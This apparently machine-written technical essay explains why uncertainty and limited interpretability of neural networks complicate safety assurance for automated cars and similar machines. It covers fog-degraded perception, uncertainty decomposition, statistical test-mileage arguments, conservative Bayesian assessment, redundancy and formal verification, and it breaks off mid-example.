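# Uncertainty and limited interpretability as sources of safety risk in AI-driven physical systems

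## How learned components control machines, and what safety assurance asks of them

An AI-driven physical system is a machine that senses and acts on the physical world and relies on at least one learned component. A learned component is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Automated cars, drones and many newer robots are examples, which engineers also call learning-enabled cyber-physical systems. The learned component is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, of which there can be millions or more. A training procedure tunes the weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

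Learned components can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, and often nobody can explain why a component gave a particular output or predict what it will give next. Both problems make it harder for the people who must decide whether a machine may operate. They complicate safety assurance, the work of giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe.

### From fog to the brakes

An automated car driving at 50 km/h down a foggy street might have to respond to a pedestrian stepping off the kerb 40 metres ahead. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes the software of such a car as a sense-plan-act loop, a cycle that runs continually and ends each time in a command to the car.

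Fog scatters light from the pedestrian out of the camera's line of sight and scatters daylight into it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, add fog to simulated driving scenes with the standard optical model:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance, and β a number that grows with the fog's density. In the densest of their three fogs, with a visibility of 50 metres, β is 0.06 per metre, so about 9% of the pedestrian's contrast survives at 40 metres. In the lightest, with a visibility of 165 metres, 49% survives. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, does worse because each pulse crosses the fog twice. At that distance, the return drops to 24% of its clear-air strength in the light fog and to under 1% in the dense one. If the fog's reflection is stronger than the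 pedestrian's, the lidar records a point that is too near. Fog barely affects radar, because radar waves are about 4 millimetres long and the droplets are at most a hundredth of that.

The perception network turns pixels and laser points into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a velocity and usually a confidence score. Rueß and Burton call this list the context model. Suppose the network scores a faint shape at 0.3 for "pedestrian", and the software lists only objects that score above 0.5. The shape is then missing from the list. The prediction step works out where each listed object will be in the next few seconds, so it computes no path for the shape. The planner chooses a route clear of all predicted paths. Staying in the current lane at the current speed meets that condition, so the actuators hold the speed.

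Rough arithmetic shows that a short delay can cause a collision. If the brakes take effect half a second after the command and slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the car needs about 23 metres to stop. It therefore stops about 17 metres short of a pedestrian who enters the list at 40 metres. If the fog delays that entry by a second and a half, the car travels another 21 metres before the brake command and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h.

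Rueß and Burton define safe emergency braking by the condition EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that from any state in a set S of safe, controllable states, the manoeuvre leads back into S. Even if every step after perception works correctly and the planner satisfies this condition for every context model it receives, the car can still hit a pedestrian whom perception left out of the object list. Lowering the detection threshold would not solve the problem, because more patches of fog would then enter the list as "ghost" objects, and hard braking for a ghost can also injure people. Some developers have trained a single network to turn camera images into steering commands, as Nvidia did in an experimental car that Rueß and Burton mention. Such a design has no object list for an engineer to check.

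### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar conditions

A network may score a person at 0.3 partly because the image is ambiguous. At 40 metres in dense fog, a pedestrian and a signpost can produce nearly the same pixels, so even the best possible estimator could only give odds. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from variation in the world or the sensors and more knowledge would not remove it. The training data may also contribute to the low score. If few training images show people in fog, the network estimates the odds poorly, and better data would improve its estimates. Uncertainty from missing knowledge, whether too little data or a wrong model, is epistemic.

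Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a component was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, in which a vision model trained on clear-weather images may behave unexpectedly in fog. They also point out that the same weather can be a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because it varies naturally, and of epistemic uncertainty if engineers modelled it badly or tested for it too little.

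The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the fog hides the pedestrian, the car should slow down or carry another sensor, but if the network was trained on too little data from foggy conditions, its developers should collect more.

Telling the two apart from the network's outputs has turned out to be hard. A common method trains several networks on the same task and asks each for an estimate (of the distance to the pedestrian, say) and a variance around it. The total then splits into two terms:

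$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(\hat y \mid x,\theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[\hat y \mid x,\theta])$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights of one network. The left-hand term is the average variance the networks predict, which engineers interpret as noise. The right-hand term measures how much the networks' estimates differ, which engineers interpret as a lack of knowledge.

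The position paper *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows how this reading goes wrong. Suppose the training data include some foggy pedestrians, and regularisation, which keeps a network from memorising its examples, leads every network to place them three metres too far away. Because the networks agree, the disagreement term stays near zero. The variance output grows to cover the error, until the reported noise variance equals the true variance plus the square of the shared error. With a true noise of 1 metre and a shared error of 3 metres, the method reports about 3.2 metres of noise and almost no uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Engineers relying on these figures would attribute the uncertainty to the fog and stop collecting data.

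Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this on an artificial curve whose left side is nearly noise-free but hard to learn, and whose right side is noisy but easy to learn. On the left, their group of networks reported inflated noise and low epistemic uncertainty. The demonstration needs a toy problem, or something like one, because the misattribution is visible only when the true noise level is known, and nobody knows that level on a road.

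Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, find that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are often almost perfectly correlated, so in practice they measure the same thing. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) collects three studies in which aleatoric measures flagged unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones, the opposite of what their definitions suggest.

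The definitions may also be flawed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet cannot be removed by any amount of data from ordinary use, although a single observation by a different mechanism removes it. The proof uses a hidden yes-or-no fact that determines the answer but leaves no trace in the ordinary data. A loose counterpart on the foggy street is a question that no amount of camera footage can settle but one radar return can. In such cases, "collect more data" is bad advice, even though the uncertainty is ignorance in the plain sense.

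Other results suggest that the two estimates can be separated. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains them along separate paths, one against measured prediction error and the other against persistent ambiguity in the labels, and reports much lower correlation across five benchmarks. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 on object-tracking video. These results weaken the claim that the estimates must always collapse into one. They are weaker evidence against Jiménez and colleagues, because a shared error can enter the noise estimate without making the two estimates correlate. Training against measured errors should reduce that problem, but only in conditions for which labelled data exist.

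A car might instead recognise that conditions have changed and slow down, but mild changes are harder to detect. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tested a detector of unfamiliar inputs on street images at three fog levels. The detector worked better the more the fog degraded the driving network's performance, and it did badly on light fog, which differs only slightly from the training images. This is partly reassuring because light fog also does less harm, but there are still conditions in which the network performs somewhat worse and the detector misses the change.

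### What people mean by understanding a network

Behavioural interpretability is the degree to which people can explain and predict what a system does on grounds they understand. The word "interpretability" covers several achievements, some of which are possible without the others.

Understanding a network's internals means being able to say what its weights compute, which takes more than having the weights. The car's developers have all the weights and can run the network on any image they have, but the arithmetic operates on pixel values, and nothing at that level corresponds to a person. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon relative to pixels, existing at a different level of meaning from the parts that produce it.

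Explaining one decision is a more modest goal. It means identifying which features of a particular image led to the score of 0.3. An explanation that holds for that image may give engineers no information about the next one. An explanation may also lack faithfulness, meaning that it sounds plausible but does not match what produced the score.

The most important ability for safety assurance is predicting how a network will behave in new conditions. An example is predicting, without images of those conditions, whether it will detect pedestrians in fog at dusk on a wet road. Understanding the network's internals and explaining its individual decisions matter for assurance largely as ways to make such predictions.

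*Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) gives an example of what success looks like. It describes a model that warns operators of a subsea cable-trenching robot up to three minutes before a harmful peak in the force on its cable guide. Scaramuzza and Tamburri chose a readable model whose coefficients engineers can inspect, and fed it features that encode what experts believed caused the peaks. The robot's forward tools sit about 15 metres ahead of the guide, so at 250 metres an hour their effect takes 3.6 minutes to arrive. An engineer who knows this can work out, without new measurements, that doubling the speed would halve the lag. The model is far from perfect, ranking a moment before a peak above an ordinary moment about 84% of the time, but people can explain why it works and where that explanation would fail. Its inputs are named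 quantities such as jetting pressure and track speed, and nobody has a comparable list for recognising a person in an image.

### What assurance of conventional software rests on

According to Rueß and Burton, traditional safety engineering assumes that a human can take over, that the system behaves deterministically, which makes tests meaningful, and that its operating context is well defined. Certification also requires a complete and correct specification before operation. An automated car does not meet most of these conditions. Emergency braking has to act faster than a human could, and developers use learning precisely where they cannot specify the operating context in advance.

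In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly (2013) derived the "4+1" principles from the standards for aircraft, railways and cars, and consider them common to all of these standards. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that gaps arise when engineers try to reach the same level of integrity for autonomous AI-based systems, and trace those gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance argument. Each of the principles is hard to satisfy in the foggy street example.

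**Requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards.** Hawkins and colleagues cite infusion pumps whose software read one keystroke as several, turning a dose rate of 10 millilitres an hour into 100. Once engineers know of that failure, they can write a requirement against it. For the perception network, the requirement "detect pedestrians" is nearly useless because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Burton and Herd call the difference between what designers intend and what they specify the semantic gap. It results in specification insufficiency, which means that the written requirements do not define safe behaviour in every situation that could reasonably arise. The training data then serve as an implicit specification. If they contain no one with an umbrella in fog, the specification omits that case, and no reviewer can find the omission by reading.

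**Detailed requirements must preserve the original intent.** In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its software allowed the spoilers to deploy only with more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or with the wheels turning faster than 72 knots, which was a sensible way to encode "on the ground". The aircraft touched down banked, on one gear, and its wheel slid on the water, so neither condition was met. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died, although the software had met its detailed requirements exactly. For a learned component, engineers must translate a goal such as "avoid collisions" into measurable properties such as the share of pedestrians detected, which capture the intent even less precisely. A 99% detection rate could mean that a network misses a random 1% of pedestrians or that it misses nearly everyone in dark clothing in fog. Burton and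 Herd add that engineers should derive these properties from the model's weaknesses, which may only become apparent in testing or operation.

**The software must satisfy its requirements.** No realistic network does so on every input, so the requirement is stated as a tolerable failure rate. Burton and Herd define the true failure rate over all inputs in the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody knows those weights for city traffic. A test set estimates the rate by counting every sample equally, so the estimate depends on the mix of conditions in the set. Suppose a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear air and 5% in fog. On a test set with 1% fog, it misses about 0.15%. The same network misses about 1.1%, roughly seven times as many, in a harbour town with fog a fifth of the time.

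**Engineers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour.** On a Boeing 777 out of Perth in 2005, the software had correctly ignored a failed accelerometer for years. But a restart had cleared the record of the fault, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to using the broken accelerometer, and the autopilot made dangerous movements. A systematic study of the design might have caught this flaw because it was in logic that people could read, unlike the flaws in a neural network. Burton and Herd use "performance insufficiency" to mean unpredictable performance in a learned component, such as erratic reactions to unseen inputs or different outputs for similar ones. Rueß and Burton cite attacks in which changing one pixel fools a network. The weakness may stay hidden until a triggering condition, such as a certain coat seen against a certain density of fog, turns it into hazardous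 behaviour.

**The "+1" principle is that confidence must match the software's contribution to risk.** At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one, so engineers need less confidence in the computer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour the same approach for AI, surrounding the learned component with simpler guards that engineers can fully assure. They also note that a guard that stops a car before it hits a pedestrian must locate the pedestrian, which again requires learned perception. Radar helps in fog, but it does not make the guard as simple as a hard-wired circuit.

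These difficulties amount to assurance uncertainty, which means not knowing whether the safety argument is complete and valid. Researchers seem to regard this as the central problem. Khan and colleagues sorted 186 studies of cyber-physical systems by the uncertainty they address, allowing several labels per study. Safety and specification uncertainty came first with 89 studies, ahead of environmental uncertainty (53), model uncertainty (53) and aleatoric uncertainty (48). Only 24 dealt with data and distribution shift, the category most closely related to learned components. The counts measure research attention, not danger, and they depend on which studies the survey included. Of the 186 studies, 72 come from one journal on industrial informatics, and many concern power grids and factories that don't use neural networks.

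### How the two problems feed each other

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that assuring a critical component requires near-complete understanding of its behaviour, and that such understanding is infeasible for machine learning.

1. If engineers cannot understand a component, they cannot rule out dangerous behaviour by analysis and must rely on testing.
2. Testing covers only the conditions that somebody sampled.
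3. Without understanding, engineers cannot say which of the untested conditions matter.

The third step weakens safety assurance the most. All testing is incomplete, even for conventional software, but someone who reads the A320's rule about weight on each landing gear can see that a landing on one gear should be tested. The perception network contains no rule to read, so engineers can't tell whether a gap in its tests is harmless or fatal.

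Uncertainty and opacity also make each other harder to fix. If engineers cannot see why the network's score for a pedestrian dropped, they cannot tell whether the cause is the fog, the training data or a bias that all their networks share, so they do not know what to fix. And an explanation of the network that they checked on clear days may be wrong in fog, for the same reason the network's outputs may be.

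One can object that step 3 is too strong, because engineers understand the world even where they do not understand the network. They know that fog lowers contrast, for example, so they test in fog. Under ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, developers similarly try to turn unknown triggering conditions into known ones. This helps with individual conditions that people think to list, but combinations are harder to cover because there are so many. Twenty yes-or-no conditions contain 4,845 groups of four. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that took four factors together, including a white truck and a brightly lit sky.

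A better objection is statistical. If the tests are a random sample of real use, each condition turns up as often as it does on the road, so the failure rate reflects its effect even if nobody knows which conditions matter. That is correct, and it would remove the need for step 3. However, the sample has to stay representative while streets, weather and software change, and for rare, deadly failures it has to be very large.

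## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

Developers need a larger random sample of real driving to demonstrate a lower failure rate. A short calculation gives the minimum sample size, which assumes that no failures occur during the test.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a regulator accepts at most one collision per 3.85 million km. Let p be the probability of a collision in any one kilometre at that limit. If the kilometres are independent trials, a car with this collision rate completes n of them without a collision with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The test has to be long enough to make such luck unlikely. If the regulator tolerates a chance of α, then

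$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

The approximation works because −ln(1 − p) nearly equals p when p is small. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and ln(1/0.05) is very close to 3. The car therefore has to drive 11.5 million km, about three times the distance in which the limit allows one collision.

The distance required depends heavily on the confidence level. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that ISO 21448 sets no minimum confidence level and uses 67% in its example. For the same limit on collisions, 67% confidence requires 4.3 million km and 99% requires 17.7 million km.

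"95% confidence" means that a car at the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% probability that this particular car is within the limit. A car twice as safe as the limit has only a 22% chance of finishing the 11.5 million km without a collision, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After a collision, the developers cannot simply keep driving until the record improves, because every extension gives a car that exceeds the limit another chance to pass. They can plan from the outset to allow one collision, but the required distance then rises to 18.3 million km.

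Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so a safety claim about deaths needs more miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that it required 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a claim about them needs only about 4 million miles.

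These are minimum distances for a car with a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. It takes longer to measure the safety of a safer car. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), it could be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until very many of them are on the road. Regulators who want this evidence before release would then get it only afterward.

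### The rates that aviation demands

Aircraft need much lower failure rates than cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. On average, a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

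Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not avoid the wait. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A line fitted to the data reaches the required rate after 23 repairs, but the later bugs appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Even then, nobody could check that the line still holds at such low rates.

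Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If software receives one input a month in use and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Flight-control software receives at least ten inputs a second, and a car's perception network also works continually, so the exception applies to neither. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or give up demonstrating reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing.

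Cars are an easier case. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) put the accident rate of an average German driver at about one per 100,000 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car matches this rate takes 300,000 accident-free hours, which a hundred cars could complete in just over four months. Popov and colleagues still consider trial driving alone impractical, because manufacturers can do only a limited amount of it and will realistically have to beat good drivers in varied conditions. If the claim has to hold separately in each of ten conditions, such as night rain or snow, the cars need 300,000 accident-free hours in each.

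### How the assumptions fail

The rule does not depend on how the car works, which makes it appealing when the car relies on a network that nobody can interpret. But it assumes that every kilometre is an independent draw from one fixed process, so the car must not change, the test conditions must match those of use, and one kilometre's outcome must not affect the chance of failure in the next.

Under distribution shift, the conditions of use no longer match the test conditions. The harbour town's fog, which multiplied the perception network's misses, could also push a car's collision rate from comfortably within the limit on its test routes to well over it in the town.

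Failures also come in clusters. Every car in a fleet runs the same network, so a week of freezing fog that causes one car to fail may cause them all to fail. A fleet that drives eleven million kilometres over one summer is never tested in those conditions, while driving the same distance over one winter counts as only one test, however many cars take part. The formula uses only distance, so it would treat the two records as equal evidence of safety.

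Software updates are probably the most awkward problem in practice. Strictly, the rule applies to one version, so each update resets the count to zero. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles an hour cover about 2.9 million km in a month. If the developers update the software monthly, a version with a perfect record supports only a claim of one collision per million kilometres, about a quarter of the distance per collision that the limit requires. The large totals that robotaxi operators publish combine many versions. Developers can replay recorded drives through new software, but Betschinske and colleagues note that changing the sensors, or even their position on the car, can make the recordings unrepresentative.

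Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) partly defend adding together the operating experience of different network versions in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. If a simple safety subsystem without machine learning catches most of the network's errors, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant as the network changes. They call this a first approximation, since an updated network makes different errors and the subsystem may be worse at catching them.

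### Starting from what the assessor already believes

Developers have some reason to think a car is safe before they send it onto public roads, and Bayesian inference takes such reasons into account. The assessor describes prior beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. But almost nobody can justify a whole distribution. Assessors often pick a convenient one, and when the test produces no failures, the data are too weak to correct the assumptions built into it.

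Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less failure-free operation. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no worse than an engineering goal ε, and a lower limit that no real car's failure rate can go below, because tyres burst, for instance. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that supports the safety claim least, so the result also holds for any of the others.

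For a test without failures, the worst prior has a simple form. It places all of the confidence θ exactly at the goal ε, because among the cars that meet the goal, this one is the least likely to produce a clean record. It places all of the remaining doubt just beyond the required rate p, because a car that is barely unacceptable is the hardest to expose. Rearranging Zhao and colleagues' result gives the distance needed to reach confidence c:

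$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{(1-\theta)\,c}{\theta\,(1-c)}$$

They applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with the goal that the car be a hundred times safer than human drivers. The distance required depends heavily on the assessor's prior confidence that the car meets this goal. An assessor who is 90% confident needs 69 million miles without a death to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. At 50% prior confidence the distance is 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical figure, and at 95% it is zero.

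The reduction in required distance is only as well justified as the choice of θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest deriving θ from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and are most hopeful about simple, verifiable safety subsystems. There is much less evidence to support θ when the safety subsystem itself needs learned perception to detect a pedestrian. Betschinske and colleagues are more sceptical. They observe that no standard method exists for turning expert knowledge into a prior, and recommend treating all failure rates as equally likely until one does. Under that assumption, the required distance is within a mile of the classical result.

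The advantage also disappears once deaths occur. To support a claim that a car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the classical method requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion. The conservative method requires more because its worst prior depends on the data. After so many deaths, that prior moves the assessor's confidence from the goal to the floor, where the car would be almost perfect and 43 deaths nearly impossible. The deaths then count as heavily as possible against the car being good. It may be that no real assessor holds such a belief, but it is consistent with the two stated beliefs.

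### How much detail the records hold

Conservative methods can mislead when records omit the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. A coarse log, unlike a detailed one, records that the monitor failed but not which of these errors it made.

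In their example, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor meets its accuracy target and wants to reach 95%. As long as the monitor makes no errors, the detailed log, which records the type of each error, and the coarse log, which doesn't, lead to the same answer. The monitor then intervenes once without need. The assessor's stated beliefs limit only the total error rate, so they are consistent with a sufficiently good monitor never making this kind of error. With the detailed log, one needless intervention therefore shows, under the worst prior, that the monitor is not good enough, and no amount of later success restores any confidence. An assessor with the coarse log cannot tell which kind of error occurred and so cannot draw that conclusion, and a finite run of successes brings confidence back to 95%.

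The assessor with less information thus ends up more confident, even though both reason as cautiously as their data permit. The total collapse depends on an extreme belief and disappears if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each kind of error, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁵. Even then, the coarse log remains a poor basis for caution, and the practical remedy is to record failure types from the start.

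When a monitor brakes and no accident follows, analysts can't observe what would have happened without the braking, so they have to reconstruct it with a model of the car and of everyone nearby. Salako and Muhammad assume the resulting labels are correct.

### Carrying evidence over after a change

After a change, an assessor can count old evidence in part, depending on how strongly they believe that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues worked this out for a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80%, 170 million.

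The last figure is more than the car needed in the first city, because the assessor had a direct belief about its failure rate there and has only a belief about how the second city compares with the first. Beyond a certain point, a longer failure-free record in the first city even weakens the safety case for the second. It suggests that the car is extraordinarily safe in the first city, and the safer the car is there, the easier it is to believe that it is less safe in the second.

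*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds a direct belief about the new conditions. In its example, a car drives in a city in autumn and winter, then continues there in spring and summer. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving scenarios, and is 80% confident for each season that the true failure rate is below one in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter.

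With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in the claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, the same effect as adding about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving raises confidence less and less, because it cannot settle the remaining doubt about whether summer is worse.

The weak point is the basis for the 90%. The comparison of 9% with 14% covers only adverse conditions that people listed, and a network may have trouble with others. If low sun through leaves causes more errors than rain does, summer could be worse for this car even though every listed condition is rarer then. The example also assumes the software does not change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. The "no worse" belief would be harder to defend after an update, because retraining can improve a network on average and still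 introduce a new weakness.

### Redundant channels and shared failures

Redundancy reduces the data in another way, by letting engineers test each part of the system against a much looser target. Suppose a car has three separate perception channels and acts on what at least two of them report. Each channel fails once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion that calls for a response, such as a pedestrian stepping out. If the channels fail independently, the probability that two or more fail together is

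$$P = 3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

or 3 in a million. To show this rate by testing the whole system, engineers need about a million failure-free demands. To show one failure in 1,000 for a single channel, they need about 3,000, and all three channels can face the same ones. Even allowing for the extra data that combining three uncertain estimates requires, the saving could exceed a factor of 100.

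If 5% of each channel's failures are shared by all three, the channels fail together in 0.05 × 0.001 of demands, or 50 in a million. Independent failures that happen to coincide add fewer than 3 in a million. The system therefore fails about 18 times as often as it would if all failures were independent, even though each channel is as reliable as before and would pass the same test.

Directly measuring whether the shared part is small enough takes as long as testing the system itself. Butler and Finelli show that the probability of any two channels failing together can't exceed the system's failure rate, so if the system's rate must be tiny, the joint rate must be too. In one of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably contain no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence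 would put the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, over 300 times too low.

Experiments on ordinary software give little reason to assume that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The assumption is easier to defend for hardware, because engineers can put the components in separate boxes with separate power supplies and inspect the result.

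Using different sensors provides part of that physical separation, since fog that blinds a camera hardly affects radar. But fog degrades both lidar and cameras, and this alone creates shared failures. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands overall but in 3% of demands during fog, which is present 2% of the time. Even if their failures are independent within fog and within clear air, both fail on about 18 demands in a million, compared with one in a million if the weather had no effect.

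Engineers can correct for fog because they know about it, but with learned components they often don't know what else the channels have in common. If developers train the networks on recordings of the same streets, with labels from the same annotators, all of the networks may lack examples of the same rare kinds of pedestrian. In conventional software, a reviewer could compare two programs and find that both contain the same mistaken rule. Two networks have no readable rules to compare, and they can share a weakness even if their weights differ. The networks that all placed a pedestrian three metres too far away are an example of a shared error, and their agreement made it look like noise.

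Statistical models can include dependence. Betschinske and colleagues point to work by Berk and colleagues on redundant sensors, which uses a distribution with an adjustable degree of correlation between sensor errors, but somebody still has to supply that degree. If joint failures occur in 50 of every million demands, engineers would need about 200,000 demands to see ten of them, and they would need to know what was really on the road for each demand. That is feasible for a rate this high, but not for the much lower rates at which redundancy would most reduce the testing required.

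### Learning from near misses

Near misses are far more common than collisions, so they provide information sooner. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses moderately extreme events to estimate the frequency of more extreme ones. Engineers choose a measure of closeness to an accident, such as the smallest gap between the car and another road user, and study the cases beyond some threshold. Under fairly general conditions, the amount Y by which such cases exceed a high threshold follows approximately

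$$\Pr(Y > y) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where σ sets the typical size of the excess and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a car comes within a metre of someone once every 10,000 km. A collision then counts as an excess of one metre. If σ is 0.12 metres and ξ is zero, about one near miss in 4,200 is a collision, or one collision per 42 million km. The car would have about a hundred near misses in a million kilometres, so the engineers could make this estimate after less than a tenth of the distance that the zero-failure rule requires.

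The estimate is sensitive to ξ, though, and with a hundred near misses the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If ξ is 0.1 and σ stays the same, the estimated rate is one collision per 4.3 million km, barely within the regulator's limit. If ξ is −0.1, it is one per 600 billion km. The first million kilometres of data would hardly be enough to distinguish between these two cases.

Results in real applications have been better than one might expect from this example. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues used recordings of everyday driving to predict collision rates. The predictions agreed with traffic statistics, and the method needed much less driving than the classical test, but its accuracy depended heavily on the chosen measure of closeness. Nobody has yet set out clear rules for choosing that measure. Betschinske and colleagues still consider the approach promising,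 partly because engineers learn about the system by studying near misses.

A simpler method also uses frequent precursors. An emergency braking system brakes needlessly only after it wrongly predicts a collision, so engineers can estimate how often wrong predictions occur and multiply that rate by the fraction that lead to braking. Wrong predictions may be common enough to count quickly, but that fraction is harder to estimate. Recordings from an earlier vehicle help only if the new system makes wrong predictions in the same kinds of situations.

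Both methods assume that accidents develop from the precursors in the data. This is reasonable for a planner that sometimes brakes a little late, because there are many degrees of lateness between a normal stop and a collision. It is less reasonable when the perception network fails to detect a pedestrian, for example in dense fog, because the car then does not brake for that person. If the recordings contain no dense fog, the near misses in them show only how the car responds to people it has detected.

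## What mathematical proof can establish about a neural network

A road test covers only the situations that occur in it, however long it lasts. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones that nobody has tried. Once training ends, a network's weights are fixed numbers and the network is a fixed function f, so engineers can try to prove a statement of the form

$$f(x) \in S \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

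where X is a set of inputs and S is the set of outputs that count as safe. Engineers call this neural network verification. A verification tool searches for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside S. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time. None of this requires anyone to understand what the weights mean, so verification looks like a way to get reliable predictions about a network that nobody can interpret.

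### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

Suppose the output is safe if y is below 3.

The check that needs the least computation tracks the range of each number. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, so y is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the claim, although the claim is true. The method ignores that both units depend on x₂. Because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ only when x₂ is −1, they cannot both be 2 at once.

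An exact check goes through the possible combinations of active units (those that receive a positive input). For each combination, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to maximise.

| Active units | y equals | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2x₁ | 2 |
| only h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| only h₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, which proves the claim. This kind of proof gets harder as networks grow, because each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units can have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all of them.

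Most of the best current tools combine cheap bounds with a limited number of cases. For inputs between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line z/2 + 1. If a tool replaces both units with this line, x₂ cancels out:

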